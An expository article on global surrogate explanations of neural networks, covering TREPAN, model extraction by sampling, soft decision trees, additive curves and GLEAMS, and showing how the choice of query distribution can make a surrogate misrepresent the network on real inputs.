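# Explaining a neural network by fitting a simpler model to sampled inputs, and the limits of sampling

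## What does it mean to explain a network with a simpler model?

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as a patient's age, temperature and blood readings, and returns one or more numbers, such as the probability of dying from pneumonia. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the known answers on a collection of examples. Someone who has the weights can compute the output for any input and still not understand what the network does in general. Craven (1996) gave three reasons in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*: there are too many weights (hundreds or thousands then, often billions now), the effect of one input feature depends on the values of the others, and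 a concept that matters in the problem is often spread over many units rather than represented by one.

One way to explain a network is to leave it unchanged and build a second model, called a surrogate, that gives nearly the same outputs and that a person can read. The surrogate may be a small decision tree (a branching series of yes/no questions about the input, with an answer at the end of each branch), a list of if-then rules, or a sum of curves, one per input feature, that a person can plot. The network still makes the predictions, and people inspect the surrogate.

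*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) fits a seven-node decision tree to a learned controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree reduces to one rule, which is to push the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. Used as a controller, the tree scored about 152, against 200 for the original, so it did not capture everything the original does. But the rule treats left and right differently, and this asymmetry led to the discovery of a gap in the controller's training. In the simulation the cart starts out moving left, and the training had hardly covered situations in which the cart moves right.

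A rule like this is a global explanation, which means it should cover the model's behaviour over all its inputs rather than explain a single prediction.

### The recipe and its objective

Building a surrogate means choosing some inputs, running the network on them and recording its outputs, then fitting the readable model to the input-output pairs. Each input given to the network is called a query. The correct answers are not needed, because the network's outputs serve as the labels.

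Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $\mathcal{G}$ for the class of readable models on offer, say all decision trees of depth three or less. Write $Q$ for the query distribution, from which the inputs come. The recipe then aims at

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), g(x))\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that measures disagreement. For a classifier it can be 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ; for numerical outputs it is usually the squared difference. The expectation is out of reach in practice, so the fitting procedure minimises an average over a finite number of queries instead. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the objective in that averaged form, and ask that the inputs be the training data or a sample that represents the network's input distribution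 well enough. Some versions put the demand for simplicity into the formula as well: *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) adds a penalty for size, such as tree depth or the number of rules, with a coefficient that sets how much fidelity the explainer will give up for a shorter explanation.

The formula selects the readable model closest to $f$ on the inputs that $Q$ makes common. The choice of $Q$ would matter much less if $\mathcal{G}$ contained $f$, since $f$ has zero loss under every $Q$. But readable classes almost never contain $f$, so every surrogate errs somewhere, and $Q$ determines how much each error adds to the loss.

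Suppose a network approves a loan applicant exactly when the applicant has high income and low debt, and the surrogate can ask only one yes/no question. Under $Q$, 40% of applicants have high income and low debt, 25% have low income and high debt, 5% have high income and high debt, and 30% have low income and low debt. A question about income gives the wrong answer for 5% of applicants and a question about debt for 30%, so the best surrogate is "approve if income is high". If the last two shares are swapped, the best surrogate becomes "approve if debt is low", even though the network is the same and the fitting found the best surrogate both times.

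More queries do not remove this dependence. Bastani and colleagues construct $Q$ by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data. They prove, under mild assumptions, that as the number of queries grows, their tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would build from exact knowledge of $Q$. This limit depends on both $f$ and $Q$, so a different $Q$ generally gives a different limit.

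The reader of an explanation usually wants it to hold on another distribution, the reference distribution $P$. This is often the distribution of the training data or of the inputs the network receives in use. The objective does not include $P$, so where $Q$ differs from $P$, a surrogate can match the network closely on inputs that rarely occur and poorly on those that occur often.

### Fidelity, accuracy and capacity

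Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the output of the surrogate $g$ matches that of the network $f$, whereas accuracy compares a model's output with the true answer. For a classifier, fidelity is $\Pr_{x \sim P}[g(x) = f(x)]$ when the inputs come from $P$. A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it covers.

People often confuse how accurate a simpler model is with how closely it agrees with the network, perhaps because both are reported as percentages on a test set. In an early experiment, described in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik trained networks to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene, and extracted a tree from each. The networks were right on 90.6% of test cases and the trees on 87.6%, but the trees agreed with the networks on only 85.7%, so they gave a different answer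 about one time in seven. The three-point gap in accuracy hides much of this disagreement because the trees were sometimes right where the networks were wrong. Such cases make a tree a slightly better classifier, but they are errors in an explanation of the network. For this reason, Bastani and colleagues want the closest approximation to $f$ even where $f$ performs badly.

Capacity is how complicated a function the surrogate can represent. With trees the explainer sets it directly: Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 internal nodes, and Bastani and colleagues allowed 31 nodes in all when they compared fitting methods. With sums of curves the limit is of another kind. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit

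$$g(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

by minimising the mean squared difference from the network's output, where $h_i$ is the curve for feature $i$. Each curve can bend as much as the data demand, which makes it a good deal more informative than a single importance score per feature. But if age and temperature have a joint effect in the network, the curves absorb whatever part of it a sum can express, and the rest drops out of the explanation. Tan and colleagues can put it back with terms in two or three features, and then there is no longer one plot per feature to look at.

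*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) describes a trade-off among a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity, and its coverage, meaning how much of the input space it has to account for. At the same complexity, reducing coverage increases fidelity.

### Explaining one prediction instead

A local explanation uses a simpler model that covers only the inputs around one case. The best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), generates variations on that case, runs the network on them and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Burkart and Huber write the local and global problems with the same formula and change only the set of inputs. A local surrogate is in effect a surrogate whose $Q$ is concentrated around one case.

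A local surrogate can be quite faithful near the input it explains, since a small enough piece of a complicated function is often nearly straight. Explaining the whole network this way is harder. Tan and colleagues point to the effort people need to read many local explanations, and doubt that these can be combined without contradictions. A global surrogate covers the whole network but can smooth over regions where the network behaves differently. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explanations Go Linear* that local methods are unstable, sensitive to their settings and computationally demanding, and that global methods miss complex patterns. In their own method, which falls between the two, a separately trained network applies a linear transformation specific to each input, and a single global surrogate works on the results. This makes the explanation more flexible but adds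 a second network to the pipeline.

### Where the idea came from

The first attempts to turn networks into rules did not fit anything. Some read the units. Craven gives a toy network with five on/off inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and an output that switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Simple arithmetic yields three rules, one of them being "on whenever the first and second inputs are on and the fifth is off". For a larger network these methods did the same for every unit and chained the results together. This uses no queries and no $Q$. It does assume that each unit behaves like an on/off switch, which units in trained networks often do not, and the rule sets tend to grow with the network even when the function it computes gets no more complicated. (Craven calls these methods "local", meaning unit by unit. That is not the modern sense of the word.)

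Other methods searched through candidate rules and tested each one against the network. With $n$ yes/no features there are $3^n$ possible rules of the form "if this and this and not that", since each feature can appear, appear negated or be left out. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion rules. Saito and Nakano published one of the earliest methods in 1988. It limited the number of conditions in a rule to reduce the search, so it could accept rules that were too general to be true of the network.

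Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed to treat rule extraction "not as a search problem, but instead as a learning problem". The function to learn is the network itself. Because running the network on any input produces a label, the learner isn't limited to a fixed set of labelled examples, as it would be in ordinary learning, and can request more wherever it has too few. Their later tree-building algorithm, TREPAN, uses this approach. It needs only the network's outputs, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it would work equally well on other opaque models.

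The vocabulary now in use came from work on making models smaller and faster. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to get the performance of large ensembles, which are collections of models that pool their predictions, from a model small and fast enough for devices like hearing aids, and they called this model compression. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the approach and named it distillation. In one of their experiments, on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's output probabilities. It had two layers of 800 units each and was no easier to read than the large one. Distillation for speed uses the same method as surrogate fitting but doesn't require $\mathcal{G}$ to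 be readable, and its practitioners value fidelity only as a means to accuracy.

Hinton and colleagues also observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, and suggested thinking of it instead as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which can be preserved in a model of a different form. A surrogate explanation depends on that view. By 2018 Tan and colleagues were calling the network the teacher and the surrogate the student, and *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) treats "global surrogate" and "model distillation" as two names for the same thing. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) more carefully distinguishes distillation into a readable model from Hinton's version. In the broad sense, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, for any purpose.

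### Queries, training data, weights

Craven and Shavlik defined their task as starting from a trained network "and the data on which it was trained". Many people who want an explanation today don't have both. There are three kinds of access to distinguish.

Query access means being able to submit inputs and see outputs. The number of queries may be limited, and the output may be only the final label, without the probabilities behind it. Access to the training data means having the examples the network was trained on, which are also usually used to construct $Q$. Access to the weights means being able to inspect the calculation itself. It includes query access, since anyone with the weights and the architecture can run the network at will, but it does not include access to the training data.

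The literature on auditing AI systems has its own terms, and they do not quite line up with this. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) black-box access means queries, white-box access adds the weights and intermediate computations, and "outside-the-box" access covers data, code and documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. So an auditor with "white-box access" may or may not have the data, and for fitting a surrogate that is a large difference. Typical positions look roughly like this:

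| Who | Queries | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the network | yes | yes | yes |
| User of a model with published weights | yes | usually not | yes |
| Outside auditor of a large AI company | yes, often briefly | rarely if ever | rarely if ever |
| Regulator | yes | varies | varies |
| Customer of an API (a paid query interface) | yes, within limits | no | no |

The auditor's row is based on fairly direct testimony. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely, if ever, receive training data or model internals, and that developers decide what they do receive. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found much the same. Evaluators in their study typically got days of access rather than weeks. The European Union's code of practice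 for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. An auditor hired by a bank to examine the bank's own credit model may well have better access.

The sources disagree about how much access regulators have to an AI system. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) place regulators among those with partial or full access to a system's internals. *AI Forensics* uses an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of someone with access only to inputs and outputs. Both are probably right, but about different regulators.

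A business that builds a vendor's model into its own service is better placed than the customer's row suggests. It has neither the weights nor the training data, but it can log what its users submit. Those logs are a sample of the inputs the model receives in that service, so if $P$ is supposed to describe that service, they may be a better guide to $P$ than the training data.

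## How is a surrogate fitted, step by step?

The simplest surrogate takes a few lines of code that train an ordinary decision tree on the network's training inputs, with the network's outputs in place of the correct answers. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, builds its global surrogate this way, with a tree of depth three.

A tree-learning program works from the top down. At each node it tries the available yes/no questions, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and divides the examples between two branches, then repeats the process on each branch. The examples run out quickly: with 300 of them and even splits, a node four levels down has about 19, and the choice of the next question depends on chance features of those 19. In ordinary learning the only remedy is to collect more data, but someone fitting a surrogate can query the network for more labels at the nodes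 that are short of examples.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, counts the relabelled training examples that reach a node before choosing a question for it. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the experiments), TREPAN generates inputs to make up the difference and runs the network on them. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle when it is used this way.

A generated input is useful at a node only if it would reach that node, so TREPAN treats the required outcome of each test on the path from the root as a constraint. For each feature, it draws a value that the constraints allow, with probability proportional to how common that value is in the training data. It draws each feature separately, which ignores most of the ways features vary together.

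TREPAN uses more complex questions than most tree learners. Each question tests whether at least m of n listed conditions hold, such as at least two of "a is true", "b is false" and "c is true". TREPAN can express that rule in one node, whereas a tree limited to one feature per question needs five. To find such a question, the algorithm starts with the best single condition and keeps adding conditions, sometimes also raising m, as long as the labels separate better.

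These questions make it harder to draw inputs, because an input can satisfy "at least one of these" in several ways. In Craven's example, one feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and another is true half the time. The path to the node requires the first to exceed 0.4, and then at least one of "the first is below 0.6" and "the second is true". Among inputs that pass the first test, those two conditions have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them to enforce, with odds of two to three, and draws the rest freely. The result only approximates a draw from the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, though Craven describes it as one. The second feature is true in 80% of TREPAN's draws, while the exact figure would be 75%. The query distribution $Q$ therefore depends slightly on how TREPAN draws inputs, as well as on the data.

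Most tree learners finish one branch before they start the next, and since they have no limit on total size, the order makes no difference. TREPAN does have a limit, so it expands the most promising node first. The score of a node $n$ is

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree, as it stands, agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that node. A node that receives half of the inputs and matches the network on 97% of them scores 0.015. A node that receives 1% of the inputs can never score above 0.01, even if the tree is wrong about every one of them, so it has to wait. If the tree reaches its size limit first, whatever the network does in that rare region stays out of the explanation.

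TREPAN also stops growing the tree at any node where the network appears to give only one answer. It keeps querying there until it has 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs get the same label. Craven derives that, if all the answers are the same, this takes $z^2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ of them, or 52, where $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is the tolerated share of exceptions and $z = 1.645$ corresponds to the confidence level. If the network gives a different label to 2% of the node's inputs, 52 random queries will miss all of those inputs about a third of the time.

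Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, on the correct answers. The percentages below come from held-out test cases, and the node counts are averages.

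| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

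The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. This is a little surprising, since C4.5 learned from the correct answers and TREPAN learned only from a network's predictions. TREPAN probably did better because it used more inputs. The heart disease data covered 303 patients, while TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question in its tree.

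Craven and Shavlik don't report how often C4.5's trees agree with the networks. That figure would show how much of TREPAN's fidelity comes from the extraction, and how much from the tendency of any two decent models of the same problem to agree. On heart disease, the accuracies of C4.5's trees and the networks differ by 13.5 points, so the two must disagree on at least 13.5% of cases. They therefore agree on at most 86.5%, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On the other three problems, the accuracy gaps are too small to show whether TREPAN's trees agree with the networks more often than C4.5's do.

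TREPAN's trees have fewer nodes than C4.5's on every problem, but each node takes longer to read because its question can list several conditions. On the promoter problem, TREPAN's trees contain an average of 23.8 conditions, against 11.2 for C4.5's. On protein coding, TREPAN's trees have far fewer conditions, with 36 against 155.

### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use the same idea with a better model of the inputs and simpler questions. They first fit a mixture of $K$ clusters to the training inputs, where each cluster follows a bell curve in every feature:

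$$Q(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji}^2).$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the weight of cluster $j$, and $\mu_{ji}$ and $\sigma_{ji}$ are its mean and spread in feature $i$. The features are independent within a cluster but can be correlated across clusters, since one cluster may contain young patients with low blood pressure and another old patients with high blood pressure.

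Every question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the path to a node amounts to a box: each feature $i$ must lie between some $s_i$ and some $t_i$, either of which may be infinite. If we restrict the mixture to a box, we get another mixture. The walls of the box cut off the bell curves, and the cluster weights change to

$$\tilde\phi_j \;\propto\; \phi_j \prod_i \Pr\big[s_i \le x_i \le t_i \mid \text{cluster } j\big].$$

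Each factor in the product is the probability that feature $i$ of an input from cluster $j$ falls within the box's limits, which the program can compute from $\mu_{ji}$ and $\sigma_{ji}$. To draw an input for the node, the program picks a cluster according to the new weights, then draws each feature from that cluster's truncated distribution. Every input drawn this way lies in the box, and the draws exactly follow $Q$ conditioned on the box.

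The obvious alternative is rejection sampling, in which the program draws from all of $Q$ and discards inputs that don't reach the node. Breiman and Shang's "born-again trees" of 1996 work this way. With even splits, one draw in 16 reaches a given node at depth four, and one in 1,024 at depth ten. A thousand draws then leave about one usable input at depth ten, so the program is as short of data as if it could not query the network. With uneven splits, even fewer draws reach the smaller side.

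With $n$ labelled inputs at a node, the program looks for the question that leaves the labels least mixed. For a region $C$, Bastani and colleagues measure the mixture by the Gini impurity, weighted by how much of $Q$ the region covers:

$$H(C) = \Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big)\cdot \Pr[C].$$

The first factor in $H$ is the probability that the network gives different labels to two random inputs from the region. The gain of a question is $H$ for the node minus the sum of $H$ for its two branches. Suppose a node receives 20% of inputs and the network approves half of them, so that $H = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. A question sends half of these inputs to a branch where the network approves 90%, and the other half to a branch where it approves 10%. Each branch then has $H = 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.018$, so the gain is $0.1 - 2 \times 0.018 = 0.064$. The program compares the gains for all features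 and thresholds at every current leaf, and splits the leaf with the largest gain.

TREPAN's score measures the error to remove at a node, whereas this score measures how much the next question reduces the mixture of labels. If a node has a lot of error that no single question can reduce, TREPAN puts it at the front of the queue, while this score puts it at the back.

As a baseline, Bastani and colleagues used CART, a standard tree learner, to fit trees of the same kind to the training inputs, labeled by the original model. Their own trees had higher fidelity on all twelve problems, mostly by small margins. For classification, they measure fidelity with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the tree's flagged cases that the original model also flags with the share of the original model's flagged cases that the tree also flags. For neural networks, their trees scored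 0.997 against CART's 0.964 on skin diseases, 0.956 against 0.949 on breast cancer, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer. For a network that predicts students' grades, the mean squared difference between the tree's and the network's predictions was 4.27 for their tree and 5.10 for CART's. The largest gain in F1 (0.900 against 0.818) was for a random forest, a large collection of trees whose predictions are combined by voting, trained on prostate cancer data from 97 patients. Extra inputs probably help most when the data set is this small, though a test set drawn from 97 patients is too small for fine comparisons.

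In one example, Bastani and colleagues trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but wrongly included the time until it returned among the inputs. They extracted ten small trees as surrogates, each from a different version of the forest. The time until return appeared in all ten trees and was the top question in six, so the surrogates revealed a flaw that was known in advance.

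In the second case, a tree extracted from a forest for diabetes risk classified some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as nail fungus. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and had perhaps received advice that lowered their risk. The tree had revealed a pattern that was present in both the data and the forest. Anyone who used the forest to allocate preventive care would have taken that care away from patients who needed it.

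The convergence theorem mentioned in the previous section is narrower than it may sound. Let $T^*$ be the tree the procedure would build if it knew every probability under $Q$ exactly, and $\hat T$ the tree it builds from $n$ inputs at each node. Then for any $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$ there is an $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\big] \geq 1-\varepsilon.$$

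The proof assumes that no two questions ever tie for the largest gain and that $Q$ has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded domain, which requires cutting off the far tails of the bell curves. It gives no formula for how large $n$ must be.

$T^*$ is also a greedy tree, built one question at a time without looking ahead, and a greedy tree can be much worse than the best tree of the same size. Suppose a network approves an application when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition holds independently half the time. Asking about either condition leaves approvals and refusals evenly split on both sides, so the gain is zero and the procedure stops immediately, even though a tree with three questions would reproduce the network perfectly. The theorem excludes exact ties like this one, but slightly uneven frequencies break the tie and still leave both gains tiny, so the procedure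 may use its first questions on a minor feature.

*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding the best tree is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. It also lists exact algorithms from 2017 onwards that faster computers have made practical. Replacing the greedy search with one of these would remove one source of error, but it would still return the best tree for $Q$. The theorem does not establish how closely $T^*$ matches the network.

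### Soft decision trees

An ordinary tree sends each input down exactly one branch, so a small change to a threshold either changes nothing or moves some inputs abruptly to the other side. This is why tree learners have to search through questions and cannot adjust them gradually as network training adjusts weights. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, make the branching a matter of probability. At node $i$ an input $x$ goes right with probability

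$$p_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w_i$ is a list of weights, one per input feature, and $b_i$ is a constant. Each leaf $\ell$ holds a fixed probability distribution $\pi^\ell$ over the possible labels. Multiplying the branch probabilities along a path gives $\rho_\ell(x)$, the probability that $x$ ends up at leaf $\ell$. If $T_k$ is the target probability for label $k$, the loss on one input is

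$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell \rho_\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log \pi^\ell_k.$$

(Frosst and Hinton print a further logarithm around the double sum, which must be a slip because the sum is negative. The formula here follows their description in words.) The explainer first chooses the depth of the tree. Training then adjusts all the nodes and leaves together by gradient descent, instead of building the tree greedily. A node can get stuck sending nearly everything down the same branch, so Frosst and Hinton add a penalty that pushes each node towards using both branches equally. They weaken the penalty with depth because an uneven split may be appropriate at lower nodes.

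A soft tree of depth eight trained on the correct answers reached 94.45% accuracy on images of handwritten digits, while the network reached 99.21%. The tree reached 96.76% when its targets combined the correct answers with the network's output probabilities. Distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% on positions from the game Connect Four, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on measurements of printed letters.

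These figures are accuracies. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, since they intended the tree to replace the network, but the accuracies put bounds on it. On the digits, the tree was wrong on 3.24% of test images and the network on 0.79%. The two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 4.03% of images, and they must disagree on at least the difference, 2.45%. Fidelity is therefore between about 96.0% and 97.6%. For the letters, where the teacher was an ensemble of networks with 95.9% accuracy, the same arithmetic gives a fidelity between 76.9% and 85.1%. That tree disagrees with its teacher on at least one letter in seven, so it is a rough explanation at best.

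A soft tree is easier to read for some kinds of input than for others. Frosst and Hinton predict from the single most probable leaf, so the explanation consists of the weights at the nodes on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every node in the tree is part of the explanation. When the inputs are images or game boards, people can view each node's weights as a picture. For example, the top node of the Connect Four tree separates games with pieces along the edges from games with pieces in the centre, which a player can understand at a glance. If the inputs were forty medical readings, each node would use a weighted sum of forty numbers, and people couldn't view the weights as a meaningful picture.

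### Sums of curves

The additive surrogates of Tan and colleagues add up one curve $h_i(x_i)$ per feature instead of branching. For a classifier, the curves approximate the logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. The logit contains much more information than the final yes-or-no label. Tan and colleagues fit the curves in two ways, which usually agree. One uses splines, smooth curves pieced together from cubic polynomials. The other uses many small trees, each based on a single feature, which follow sudden jumps better but produce more jagged curves.

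This method fits the surrogate to the training inputs, each labelled once by the network, so $Q$ is the training data. Unlike TREPAN, it generates no inputs. Someone without the training data can use other unlabelled inputs that resemble it.

The curve for a single feature can leave out its joint effects with other features. Suppose that the network's output contains the term $x_1 x_2$, and that $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, independently of $x_2$. Since $x_1$ averages to zero, the term also averages to zero for any value of $x_2$, and so adds nothing to the curve for $x_2$. Tan and colleagues found this with an artificial function. If $x_1$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, its average would be one half, and the curve for $x_2$ would gain a slope of one half, even though the network was the same. A flat curve therefore shows only that a feature has no effect on average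 over $Q$, and the feature may still affect the output for particular inputs.

Tan and colleagues compared their curves with three other ways to get one curve per feature. The best known is partial dependence, which sets a feature to a given value in every example and averages the network's outputs. Another averages SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features, over examples that share a feature value. On five data sets, the fitted curves matched the network at least as well as any alternative. For loan scores, the root-mean-squared error was 1.71 with the fitted splines, 3.85 with partial dependence and 4.83 with averaged SHAP values. For bicycle rentals, the three errors were nearly equal, at 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96.

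The network's error in predicting bicycle rentals was 0.38. The best additive surrogate's error in matching the network's predictions was more than twice that, which suggests that the network relies heavily on combinations of features.

Several checks suggest that the curves describe the network and not just patterns in the data. Two networks of different sizes, trained on the same artificial data, produced different curves, and the more accurate network's curves were closer to the true function. In another test, Tan and colleagues added 1 to the rental figures whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network, and found a bump of about that height in the humidity curve.

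Tan and colleagues also used the curves on a credit data set, where each of 16 features should move the prediction in only one direction. The curves did this for 15 features, but the curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened an account rose where it should have fallen. They then varied that feature in each example, and the network's output rose in 70% of them, which confirmed the problem. It seems right to use a surrogate this way, finding possible problems in its curves and then testing for them in the network.

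### Newer designs

Recent work mostly varies the kind of readable model or the way of searching for it. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve sets of if-then rules, selecting for both conciseness and resemblance to the network. They report that this works even without the original training data. *SymTorch* (2026) fits algebraic formulas to individual components of a network, and can then run the network with the formula in the component's place. The inputs for each fit are the numbers the rest of the network passes to that component, so they still depend on which examples someone chose to run through the whole network.

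Piaggesi and colleagues change the features the surrogate uses. An extra network takes an input $x$ and produces a table of weights $W(x)$, which turns the original features into a few new ones, $z = W(x)\,x$. The surrogate is then an ordinary linear model or tree on $z$. Because the conversion is linear for any given input, weights on the new features can be converted back to weights on the original ones. If the surrogate gives new feature $r$ the weight $\beta_r$, then original feature $j$ has the weight $\sum_r \beta_r W_{jr}(x)$ for that input. Training pushes similar inputs towards similar tables, so that explanations don't change abruptly between them.

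On artificial classifiers with four features, a linear surrogate of this kind reproduced 87.6% of outputs, compared with 78.3% for a linear surrogate on the raw features. With 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant, the advantage disappeared (73.3% compared with 75.8%). For decision rules, a plain tree on the raw features recovered the true logic best. Piaggesi and colleagues expected this because the classifiers in that test were trees on the raw features. Their real-data experiments tested the method on ensembles of trees, so they don't show how well it explains neural networks.

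The added flexibility also makes the surrogate somewhat harder to read. A neural network sets the weights on the original features, and they differ from one input to the next. The single model that covers all inputs is written in terms of $z$, which has no fixed meaning for a reader. Where the surrogate disagrees with the original model, the method substitutes the explanation of the nearest case on which they agree. This guarantees that the output given with each explanation matches the original model's, so agreement between the two models is no longer evidence that the explanation is good.

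*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024), by contrast, changes the queries. It assumes every feature has a known range, so the possible inputs form a box, and spreads its queries evenly through the box using Sobol points, a sequence designed to leave no large gaps. It then divides the box into cells and fits a linear model in each. To decide where to cut a cell, it fits one linear model to the whole cell, sorts the points along each feature, and keeps a running total of the linear model's errors, multiplied by the input values. The total stays near zero if the network is close to linear in that cell. GLEAMS cuts where the total is furthest from zero, because the network's behaviour changes there. It stops cutting a cell when the linear model accounts for 95% of the variation in it, or when the cell has too few points left.

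This needs only the ranges from the training data, and one set of queries yields both a global explanation and a local one for every input. Visani and colleagues checked whether the features that GLEAMS ranks as important are those that change the output most when they vary alone. For a network that rates wines, the rank correlation over the whole box was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for SHAP and 0.89 for partial dependence. For a network that predicts house prices, the correlation within cells was −0.19, compared with 0.82 for SHAP. Visani and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of features, which makes the network's surface more complicated, and expect more queries to help. The method also requires every feature to be continuous.

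GLEAMS computes one importance score per feature by averaging the absolute slopes over all cells, weighting each cell by its volume. The weights don't depend on how many real inputs fall in a cell. In the house-price model, a large cell of enormous houses with one bathroom would count for more than a small cell that contains most of the houses people buy.

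## What goes wrong when the sampled inputs do not match the real ones?

Evenly spread queries have the same weakness as the volume weights in GLEAMS, and a small example shows how much harm it can do.

Suppose a network $f$ takes a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if $x$ is below 0.05 or above 0.6, and 0 otherwise. In the reference distribution $P$, 95% of real inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other 5% are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. The explainer has no information about $P$ and queries the network evenly over the whole range, so $Q$ is uniform. The surrogate is a decision tree with one threshold.

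| Surrogate | Where it differs from the network | Fidelity on uniform queries | Fidelity on real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above 0.6, otherwise 0 | below 0.05 | 95% | 52.5% |
| 1 below 0.05, otherwise 0 | above 0.6 | 60% | 97.8% |
| always 0 | below 0.05 and above 0.6 | 55% | 50.3% |

The stretch below 0.05 is 5% of the range but holds 47.5% of the real inputs, because it is half of the interval that holds 95% of them. The stretch above 0.6 is 40% of the range and holds only 2.2% of the real inputs.

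The explainer who queries evenly therefore ends up with the first surrogate, although the second is the best one for real inputs. The two give opposite explanations of the network, since high values of $x$ produce a 1 in the first and low values do in the second. On real inputs the first surrogate is hardly better than one that always outputs 0, since it outputs 0 for about 98% of them while the network outputs 1 for about half.

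The fitting procedure does not reveal this problem. If the explainer holds out some of the uniform queries as a test set, the surrogate scores 95% on those too.

### How much worse can it get?

Write $\text{error}_Q(g)$ for the share of queries on which the surrogate $g$ and the network disagree, and $\text{error}_P(g)$ for the same share among real inputs. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the two distributions. Then

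$$\text{error}_P(g) = \int \mathbf{1}[g(x)\neq f(x)]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; \max_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \text{error}_Q(g).$$

The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, also written $dP/dQ$, measures how many times more common an input is in reality than among the queries. The inequality replaces it with its largest value, which can then come out of the integral. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive the bound this way for ordinary learning. (Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct output for each input stays the same. For a surrogate this always holds, because the network is a fixed function.)

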